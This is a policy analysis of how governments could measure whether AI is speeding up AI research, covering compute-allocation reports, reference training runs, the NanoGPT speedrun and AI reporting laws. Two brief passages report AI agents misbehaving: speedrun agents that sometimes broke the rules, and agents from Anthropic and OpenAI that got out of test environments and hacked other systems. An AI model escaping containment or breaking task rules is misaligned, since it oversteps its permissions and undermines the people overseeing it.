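A strict reader could reach the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The estimate that includes all developers' models is only 1.4. METR also warns that Anthropic's earlier rate may have been unusually slow, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. The second condition depends on whether "compute" includes R&D compute. If it does, Tadepalli's objection applies directly, though "plausibly attributable" is a low standard and a 44% share might meet it.

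It also matters whether the doubling has to come from AI alone. In April, Anthropic's system card for Mythos reported that the company was well short of a sustained doubling attributable to AI. METR's figures imply an AI-driven speedup of 1.7×, which would still fall short by that standard. But as Cotra describes the policy, total progress has to double and AI has to be a plausible cause, so the same figures would be enough.

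Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much wording can matter near a threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97×, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

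METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main assessment, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But it said those models could plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already. The two judgments are compatible because such a threshold is meant to be crossed before models become dangerous.

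METR (2026) had raised related problems in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are poor at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's more important criticism was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low.

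None of the available measurements is precise enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The AECI interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and it doesn't include the uncertainty about causes. A company that waits until its best estimate passes 2 could be well beyond the threshold before it acts. If Anthropic had agreed to act once a doubling was plausible, its private estimate in August would have been enough to require action.

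## Accounts of how developers divide their compute

Anthropic could largely settle Tadepalli's objection by regularly reporting how it divides its compute between training, experiments and customers. In September 2026, it published two figures on this division, both for a single week in July. For longer periods, outsiders have had to estimate the division from financial documents.

### What a change in the division can do

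Suppose a company's total compute doubles in a year and the share it uses for experiments rises from 40% to 60%. Experiment compute then triples, because 2 × 0.6/0.4 = 3. With the exponent of 0.45 from Ryan Greenblatt's equation in the previous section, and no change in labour,

rise in the pace of software progress = 3^0.45 ≈ 1.6×

AI has contributed nothing to this speedup. But an outsider who knew only that total compute had doubled would expect a speedup of 2^0.45, or about 1.37×, and would look for another cause of the remaining factor of 1.2. If the outsider attributed that factor to AI, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour would imply that AI had raised research labour by about 1.4×.

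The outsider can also overestimate how much hardware contributes. If total compute doubles in a year while the experiment share falls from 60% to 30%, experiment compute stays the same. Any speedup that year must come from labour or better ideas, but the outsider would still credit part of it to the extra chips.

### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company allocates its compute. Anthropic included compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

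EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that from 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute and AI-driven research and development took about 12%. Anthropic suggests that such measurements could support a rule that reserves compute for safety or limits the compute that AI research agents may use.

Neither share separates final training runs from experiments, the division that matters most for attribution. Both are fractions of an unstated total, so they would stay the same if Anthropic tripled its R&D compute and divided it the same way. The two shares may also overlap, since AI agents may do some of the safety research, so it isn't safe to add them and treat the other 82% as human-led capabilities work.

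A single week can also be unusual. Suppose safety work uses 6 units out of 100 and one large training run uses 50. If the run ends and its chips go to customers, the total falls to 50 and the safety share rises to 12%, though safety work hasn't changed. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training, so its share of compute doesn't represent the company's overall effort.

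Anthropic also measures how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads, which helps in interpreting the 12%. Claude led 26% of this work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February. To get these numbers, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July records into categories, had Claude investigate how staff did each kind of work, and had a separate Claude model rate the degree of automation, according to IT之家.

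Claude may therefore lead mostly work that needs little compute, such as writing code or analysing results, while people direct the large runs. That would fit METR's finding that AI working alone could not yet contribute much to the most important parts of training. But the two percentages cover different months and measure different things. "AI-driven" compute may also include the experiments that agents start, or only the computation that runs the agents.

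### Estimates from spending

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, starting from documents that OpenAI shared with investors that September and that journalists later saw. The documents listed the year's spending as $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running models for customers) and $1 billion for research. OpenAI had spread its research costs over several years, so Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of R&D compute.

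Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, the ones that directly produced the models OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. For the largest model, GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of H100 chips (40,000 to 100,000), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the price per chip-hour ($1.50 to $3). The geometric midpoints of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million. For the other models, it estimated the FLOP used and converted them to dollars. Together, the final runs cost about $500 million, or a tenth of R&D compute spending. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work.

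The exact share of R&D compute spending that went to final runs is uncertain. The investor documents relied on projections for the last quarter. A three-year schedule for research costs would also raise R&D compute spending to $6 billion and lower the share to 8%. Even if the final runs cost twice as much as Epoch AI estimates, they would still account for only a fifth of the total.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) compared the two companies with OpenAI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

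| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what worked. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share would be about 12%, though that estimate is too low because Denain and Wu could not remove the experiments behind those models from the total.

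These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Chips used for experiments sit idle more than chips in final runs, between jobs or while someone fixes a bug. If utilisation is 40% in final runs and 20% elsewhere, final runs that take 10% of the spending perform 18% of the FLOP. A government that compares one company's spending shares with another's FLOP shares could mistake this difference for a difference in strategy.

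### Anthropic's spending and its speedup

Financial figures also allow a rough test of Tadepalli's objection. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a 60/40 split. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, less than a third of it for serving customers. If nearly all the rest went to R&D, R&D's share rose from 60% to at least two-thirds. That shift alone would increase R&D compute by only about a tenth.

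Growth in the total could have added more. Anthropic's cloud spending rose 2.7× from 2024 to 2025, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. Compared with the quarterly average for 2025, that implies growth of almost 5× a year.

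For Tadepalli's model to hold, R&D compute would have had to reach about 1.7 to 2.4 times its old trend. Spending figures, combined with the higher R&D share, suggest that it reached about 1.9 times the trend after one year if the old trend was 2.7× a year, but only about 1.3 times if the old trend was the 4× average since 2023. So extra R&D compute could have contributed as much as Tadepalli thinks, or much less. Chip prices also rose in early 2026, so compute grew more slowly than spending.

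OpenAI's recent totals are $16.3 billion in 2025 and a commitment of about $50 billion for 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple. Applying the 2024 split to those totals would be a guess, because reinforcement learning and research agents have become much more important since then.

### The cost of individual inventions

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, checked whether each invention needs a great deal of compute, as one might expect if experiments use most of a company's R&D compute. He studied 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers described their methods in detail. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that the researchers' chips could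 perform.

| Innovation | Year | Total FLOP | Capacity (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (cuts text into word fragments) | 2016 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm (a simpler form of normalisation) | 2019 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO (divides a model's memory between chips) | 2020 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

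The transformer needed only one machine with eight chips. ZeRO needed almost no training, because its inventors only had to show that it worked across many chips. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible FLOP. The FLOP used for the other 27 grew 2.5× a year (95% confidence interval 1.9× to 3.4×). Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3× a year, so cheaper chips alone don't explain this growth.

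Barnett then estimated that capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, or limiting hardware to eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the requirements are rising, and if the trends continue, by 2028 the median innovation that needs substantial training will use 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware capacity will equal about 1,000 H100s.

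These amounts are tiny compared with what companies spend. At $2 per chip-hour and 20% utilisation, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute outside its final runs would buy about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than two million times the compute in FlashAttention's published experiments. Some of the money went to synthetic data and basic research, but much of the gap probably comes from compute that Barnett's method leaves out. A paper usually reports the idea that worked, not the failed attempts before it, and other researchers often do the large runs that show whether the idea still works at scale. The catalogue also excludes post-training and the secret methods of closed developers.

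Barnett's results show that testing an idea can take little compute once someone knows which idea to test, not that experiment compute is unimportant. Outsiders who count chips could therefore miss a gain from AI agents that choose ideas better.

### Categories and their boundaries

To help with attribution, a compute report would need at least five categories. Each has a boundary that can change the result.

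| Category | What it covers | Difficult case |
|---|---|---|
| Final training | Every stage of the runs that produce a finished model | A finished model that the company keeps for its own use |
| Experiments | Trials of new methods, at any size | A full-size run that fails |
| Synthetic data | Writing and filtering text with AI for use in training | Answers to customers that the company later trains on |
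| Customer inference | Running models for users | Models that a cloud company runs for its own customers |
| Internal inference by research agents | Running the AI agents that plan, write and analyse experiments | The experiments that those agents start |

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a similar report with two more categories, one for classifiers that check for misuse and one for idle chips, such as spares and new racks that have not started work. They designed it to slow AI development, so it mainly distinguishes work that improves capabilities from work that doesn't. Final training and experiments fall in the same group, so a government interested in attribution would need to separate them.

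Reinforcement learning is the hardest case to classify. The model generates many attempts at a problem, and the developer then adjusts its parameters to favour the successful ones. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take most of the compute. Dean and Larsen count these attempts as internal inference, but Denain and Wu count reinforcement learning as part of the final training run.

Leaving the attempts out of final training makes extra computation look like algorithmic progress, just as counting only pretraining does. Suppose a company uses 30 units of compute for pretraining and 10 for reinforcement learning, of which 8 go to writing attempts. The next year it still uses 30 for pretraining but raises reinforcement learning to 50, with 40 for attempts. Final training compute doubles from 40 to 80 if it includes the attempts, but grows only 1.25×, from 32 to 40, if it excludes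 them. Using the second figure would inflate the apparent gain in efficiency by 1.6×. The simplest remedy is to report compute for attempts on a separate line that identifies the training run it belongs to.

Failed runs make the split hard to measure because a company may not know which runs are final until they end. For example, a company might use 100 units of R&D compute, with 20 on each of two full-size runs and 60 on smaller trials. If both runs produce finished models, experiments make up 60% of the total. If one fails and the company relabels it as an experiment, that share rises to 80%, although the company has tested no more ideas. In Greenblatt's equation, this would look like a 14% rise in the pace of progress. Companies could avoid the problem by classifying each run when it starts and reporting later changes separately.

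A similar error arises when a company doesn't release a model. Epoch AI's estimate counts a training run as final only if the resulting model was released or announced, which was reasonable for 2024. For a company that now keeps its strongest models for internal use, the same rule would overstate the share of compute used for experiments and understate the company's training compute.

Accounting for research agents takes two figures, one for the compute that runs them and one for the compute they control. An agent might use 5% of a company's chips to plan and write code, then start experiments that occupy 30%. The log that Dean and Larsen propose would link each job to the agent that launched it, so a company could report both figures.

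Spending on customer inference is hard to compare because most of it runs on rented machines and leading developers account for it differently. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic pays for the compute its cloud partners use to serve Claude, whereas OpenAI did not pay for the compute Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models. That compute may have been up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding a quarter to OpenAI's 2024 spending, all for customer inference, would lower the R&D share from 74% to 59% even though its research would be the same.

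### Checking a company's account

Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor would have to check both that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims and that the company has no chips it can't see. The second check matters for attribution even if nobody intends to deceive. If a developer moved some experiments to a rented cluster that its report didn't cover, its software would appear to improve faster than its reported experiment compute could explain.

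Companies would have a stronger motive to distort the figures if a law limited some uses of compute. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes counting doubtful work as capabilities research, since wrongly exempting such work would do more harm than wrongly including it. It also treats activities that use little compute as negligible. Both rules make sense for a cap, but for attribution the first would exaggerate research compute, and the second would overlook inventions that needed little compute, such as a quarter of those in Barnett's catalogue.

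Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks, with an estimate of its error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company classed as not improving capabilities. Companies would first publish it through the safety frameworks that California already requires, and later through financial disclosures or another channel with penalties for false statements. With additional safeguards, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. That would be enough to detect a rise in the experiment share from 40% to 60%, if the report listed experiments separately.

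## Reference training runs at a fixed amount of compute

A reference training run would complement compute accounts, which show what a developer puts into research, by measuring how much more efficient its methods have become. The developer trains a model with its current methods at a fixed compute budget, then uses the scaling curve of last year's methods to estimate how much compute those methods would have needed for the same result. Dividing that amount by the budget gives the efficiency gain, which Forethought calls the compute-equivalent gain. Because the budget stays the same, a developer can't raise the figure just by paying for a bigger run.

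As of early December 2026, no developer publishes such a measure and no government requires one. The measurements Anthropic released in September don't include one, and the loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic come without compute figures.

### Two ways to calculate the gain

In November 2026 Davidson called on AI companies to publish this kind of data and worked through an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it trains a new model with better methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the scaling curve for the 2025 methods, they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so

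full-size gain = 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

Davidson guesses that the rumoured gains of 10× a year come from calculations like this. The company could instead train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 budget. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller model, then

scaled-down gain = (2.5 × 10²⁵) / 10²⁵ = 2.5

The full-size gain is larger because some of the new methods work better in bigger runs. It is the right number for describing progress in 2026, since multiplying it by the threefold rise in compute gives the tenfold rise in effective compute. But Davidson wants to know whether there could be what he calls a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves through better algorithms alone while compute stays almost constant. In that case, a company could not move a new method to a much bigger run, so it would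 get only the 2.5× gain.

Calculating the scaled-down gain also requires less extrapolation. The company in the example never used its 2025 methods above 10²⁵ FLOP, so it has to extend the scaling curve for those methods tenfold to calculate the full-size gain, but only 2.5-fold to calculate the scaled-down one.

### From the gain to r

Davidson ultimately wants to estimate r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Suppose research inputs grew 2.7× during the year in the example. The full-size gain then implies an r of ln 3.3 / ln 2.7, or about 1.2, while the scaled-down gain implies about 0.9. In many models, progress speeds up by itself if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, so the two calculations would lead to opposite predictions.

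Davidson still expects the correction to be small, because he thinks companies compare their methods every few months and training compute doesn't grow much in that time. In his example, the two calculations would differ by about 7% instead of 33% if the company made the comparison every quarter and both compute and scale-dependent improvements arrived evenly over the year.

A reference run gives only the numerator of the ratio, since the denominator requires a count of human research, AI research and experiment compute.

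### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public example of a repeated training test is the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024 from code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Contributors compete to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on one machine with eight H100 chips. The model has 124 million active parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2. Everyone uses FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The loss is measured on the first 10,485,760 tokens of FineWeb's validation set, according to flukeskywalker's *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*.

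The speedrun measures how long training takes to reach a fixed result, whereas a reference run measures the result reached with a fixed amount of compute. Q Labs' slowrun competition is closer to a reference run. In its two capped tracks, contributors try to reach the lowest loss in either an hour or 15 minutes on an eight-chip machine.

The speedrun's starting time was 45 minutes, according to the record history on Ecosyste.ms. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, METR (2026) classified the records by where their ideas came from:

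| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly | A new version of the FlashAttention library | 6.7× |
| Adapted from other work | A pattern of connections between layers from U-net, an image model | 3.0× |
| Invented for the speedrun | The Muon optimiser | 1.6× |

On a log scale, imported ideas account for more than half of the gain. Contributors spent the early months catching up with published research, and Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records. About a third of the later records were inventions. METR also rated each idea's originality, and those it rated shallow or moderate, from software upgrades to adaptations that took some expertise, produced about 21× of the 31× gain. But the speedrun has had some influence on large models, since the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon.

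This catching up makes a yearly rate hard to state. A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5× a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, spreads the gain over the years since GPT-2's release in 2019 and gets 1.61× a year. The slower rate is a better guide to research progress, because many of the ideas took years to develop. A leading company would mostly avoid this problem by comparing its methods with its own from a year earlier, but a company that had fallen behind could still show a large gain by copying its rivals.

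Gundlach also used Claude to assign each record to one type of improvement. Changes to the model's architecture, such as different activation functions or connections between layers, contributed most. He then separated savings in FLOP from savings from using the chips better. Better chip use added up to only about 1.1× over the whole competition, probably because Karpathy's starting code was already efficient. A measure based on FLOP would therefore have captured nearly all the progress.

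METR has also estimated how much human work went into the records. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, it interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both approaches gave about 16 hours per 1% speedup, most of it spent on ideas that failed. The total speedup was 33-fold by then, which implies about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. The estimate also isn't enough to calculate r, because it leaves out the research behind the imported ideas, and an average doesn't show whether each 1% took longer as the easy ideas ran out.

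In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) described a method that cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. This improvement was larger than all the others since 2025 combined, and it brought the total speedup to about 400-fold. The method gives the model hints retrieved from short sequences of tokens, called n-grams. A government that tracked only this test could have mistaken the sixfold jump for a software-led acceleration, but the hints would probably help a large model much less, because it learns common short sequences anyway.

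### AI agents in the speedrun

Four of the 77 records that METR classified credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, unnoticed, for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but recent human records were similar. Outsiders don't know how many failed attempts or how much compute the agents' successes took.

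*NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, is a more systematic comparison. It covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun that focuses on optimisers. Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record, Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. A government could repeat a test like this with each new model to track AI's research ability separately from a company's total progress. The results would need careful interpretation, because a model's training data may include the winning ideas.

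### What 124 million parameters leave out

Gundlach compares the speedrun with models trained on about 10¹⁸ FLOP, one ten-millionth of 10²⁵. Improvements that help only in large runs have little measurable effect at that size. None of the speedrun's improvements clearly depends on large scale, and Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some are unlikely to scale to larger models. Gundlach found that the gains were only slightly smaller in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but that model is also tiny by current standards.

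Because the dataset is fixed, these runs don't measure any gain from better data. A run on eight chips also can't show how well a method works across thousands, or the value of engineering that mainly makes bigger models possible.

The speedrun doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, and a model this small would be a poor test of it. Developers can only reward a model's successes if it can already solve some problems, and Forethought cites evidence that small models stop improving much sooner than large ones.

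### Choosing the budgets and the data

A version for government reporting would need training runs at several compute budgets. In Davidson's example, tripling compute makes the gain from the new methods 1.33 times larger. The table extends that pattern to smaller runs. The costs are based on $2 per chip-hour and chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% utilisation.

| Budget (FLOP) | Efficiency gain | Cost of one run |
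|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.75× | $140,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.4× | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁵ | 2.5× | $14 million |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3× | $42 million |

A government that saw only the smallest run would think the company's methods had got worse. With runs of several sizes, it could estimate how fast the gain grows with scale, and so how much of the company's progress would continue if training compute stopped growing. As training runs get bigger, the developer would have to add larger reference runs and keep the old ones for continuity.

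Fixing the dataset isolates improvements to the recipe, but letting the developer choose its data captures more of what makes training more efficient. To measure both, a developer could use its current recipe to train once on last year's dataset and once on this year's. It would also have to report the compute used to produce any synthetic data, because omitting it could inflate the gain, as distillation does.

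Even with these precautions, the effect of data is easy to misread. Karpathy used about a tenth of the training tokens to match the smallest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the best ending for a passage. Gundlach notes that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, which is inefficient, and suspects that better text accounts for only a 2× to 4× gain. Karpathy's dataset may also simply resemble HellaSwag more closely than GPT-2's did.

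### Targets and post-training

Loss is the more practical target for pretraining, because it improves smoothly even in small models that fail nearly every question on a hard benchmark. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that the most important thing at first is how loss changes within one family of models, not how companies compare. Reference runs need only the comparison within a family, since each developer tests its new methods against its own older ones. Measuring loss per character on several kinds of text would guard against distortions from a new tokenizer or mix of training data.

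Reference runs that leave out post-training would miss the gains from reinforcement learning, but these gains are hard to measure. Reinforcement learning comes after data selection and pretraining, so an experiment that includes it has many more variables to control. The main benefit of reinforcement learning may be that models get better at unfamiliar tasks, and Forethought knows of no clear public measure of that.

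A developer could keep a capable pretrained model unchanged, apply each year's post-training to it with a fixed amount of compute, and score the resulting models on benchmarks with a fixed limit on output tokens. This would isolate the gain from post-training, but methods designed for newer models might work badly on the old one, which would make the measured gain too small.

### How often to repeat the runs

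Quarterly runs would give a government early warning if progress sped up. A gain of 2.5× a year is about 1.26× a quarter. If the pace doubled on a log scale, to 6.25× a year, the quarterly gain would rise to 1.58×. With a measurement error of about 10%, that change could be visible within one quarter. In the earlier calculation based on released models, detection took five months even under favourable assumptions.

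Research progress is uneven, so one fast quarter would not establish a lasting change. For example, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that after the speedrun's stall in 2025, the record fell from about 3 minutes to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. After an unusual result, a government would do better to ask what had changed and watch the next two or three rounds.

### Cost and secrecy

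Runs at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP would together cost about $15 million, or about 0.15% of the almost $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. Tuning the methods at each compute budget could multiply the cost several times, but the total would still be a small expense for a leading company. Smaller developers would need smaller compute budgets, because four rounds of these runs a year would cost more than a quarter of what the Chinese developer Z.ai spent on R&D compute in the year to June 2025.

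Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Publishing an efficiency gain reveals far less than describing the methods, but rivals could infer from gains at several compute budgets that a company had found something that works especially well at large scale. That kind of concern led Anthropic to redact the estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's assessment, while OpenAI accepted a similar risk when it published its loss curve.

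Companies could report the full results to a government in confidence and publish a rounded figure some months later. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre*, a podcast episode from Forethought (2026), argues for publishing the data itself, because most of the evidence about whether AI could rapidly improve its own algorithms is inside AI companies.

### Deliberate underperformance

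A developer that wanted to seem slow could leave its best methods out of the reference run. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks a developer would lose almost nothing by gaming a limit on pretraining loss. Underperforming in a reference run would be even easier, since customers never use the resulting model.

An auditor can partly check a reference run against the developer's commercial models. Suppose the company in Davidson's example reports a gain of only 1.2× at 10²⁵ FLOP. Its commercial model shows a gain of 3.3× at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain would have had to almost triple while compute tripled. The strongest scale dependence that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, grows only about 1.5× when compute triples. The auditor should therefore suspect that the company left a method out of the reference run. The auditor needs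 to know the commercial model's training compute, and the check fails if the company keeps a new method out of both models.

Limits on development would strengthen the incentive to underperform on reference runs. Lorica reports that Anthropic has pointed out that companies under a limit on pretraining loss could spend the time finding better ways to train models. Reference runs could reveal that progress before anyone used it to build a larger model, so companies would have a reason to hide it.

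### Tuning to the test

A company raising money might want to exaggerate its progress, and it could do so by tuning last year's methods badly. The simplest safeguard is for the developer to file its old code, scaling curve and trained models with an auditor before it begins the next round of training runs.

A developer could also look for tricks that help only at the reference budgets, as some speedrun contributors have done without intending to mislead. Auditors could discourage this by occasionally adding a budget without telling the developer in advance. AI agents that do the tuning would need supervision too. When Prime Intellect had Codex and Claude agents work on the speedrun, its staff intervened about 100 times, mostly for routine checks but sometimes because agents had broken the rules.

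The speedrun's test text is public, so contributors can adjust their methods to it over many attempts. For a reportable version, an outside body could keep the text hidden and score the models on the developer's machines, under an auditor's supervision. It would need to replace the text regularly, because developers learn some information about even a hidden test each time they see a score. Each time it changed the text, it would have to score the old models again, or an easier test could look like an improvement in methods.

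## What reporting laws ask for and what they leave out

Among the main AI laws in the EU and the United States, only the EU's AI Act requires developers to report training compute. None requires them to carry out a reference training run or to report total R&D compute, how they divide it between uses, pretraining loss, or the share of research that AI does. Lawmakers wrote these laws to reduce catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, so companies mostly have to describe how they manage those risks.

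### An American duty that lapsed

The US government once came close to collecting useful data on compute. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from two groups. Companies developing powerful general-purpose models had to describe their training activities, security measures and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

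The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences, and to clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size would need 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, it could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

The department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have required companies to notify the department every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any new large cluster, including those planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. The rule would have covered training runs for all models, including those meant only for internal use.

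The quarterly notice had to identify the training run but did not have to give its exact compute. Officials could probably have obtained that figure through follow-up questions, which could cover any activity related to training and were not limited to the listed topics.

The cluster reports would also have helped officials tell whether hardware or algorithms drove a company's progress. If its models had begun to improve twice as fast while its clusters grew at their usual rate, officials could have ruled out a sudden expansion of the company's own hardware, though not a shift of existing chips from serving customers to running experiments. Rented machines would have been harder to track, because whoever possessed a cluster had to report it, and that is often a cloud company.

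President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a June 2026 order that expands national security oversight of advanced models but keeps it voluntary.

### Training compute under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also keep technical documentation, including the computational resources and time that training took, and give this to the Commission's AI Office on request.

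The Act counts compute more broadly than most outside estimates do. According to its preamble, training compute includes all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. An official using this figure would avoid some of the false efficiency gains that come from counting pretraining alone. But the figure would still leave out the compute used to train an older model that wrote the synthetic data.

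Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

The AI Office could therefore build a table of training compute for the leading models sold in Europe. Under the earlier calculation's favourable assumptions, reported compute cut the time needed to detect a doubling in the pace of algorithmic progress from about 11 months to 5. But the Act sets no regular schedule for submitting the documentation, so the office would have to keep requesting it. It would also learn nothing about experiments, which probably use most of a leading company's R&D compute.

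Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that a company keeps to itself. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also exempts some models used purely for internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The disagreement began to matter in practice in 2026, after AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argued that the research exemption means the Act doesn't cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, a company could use its strongest model to speed up research for months before European officials had any right to its compute figures.

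### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three laws share a template. Under SB 53, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models have the heaviest duties if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

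When one of these large developers releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. The report must include the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, and summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York requires the same reports as California. A developer can comply fully without disclosing anything about compute or efficiency.

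#### Summaries about internal use

All three states also require companies to submit summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Companies send these to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York and, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), the emergency management agency in Illinois. In California and New York, the summaries are due every three months by default. California lets a company choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

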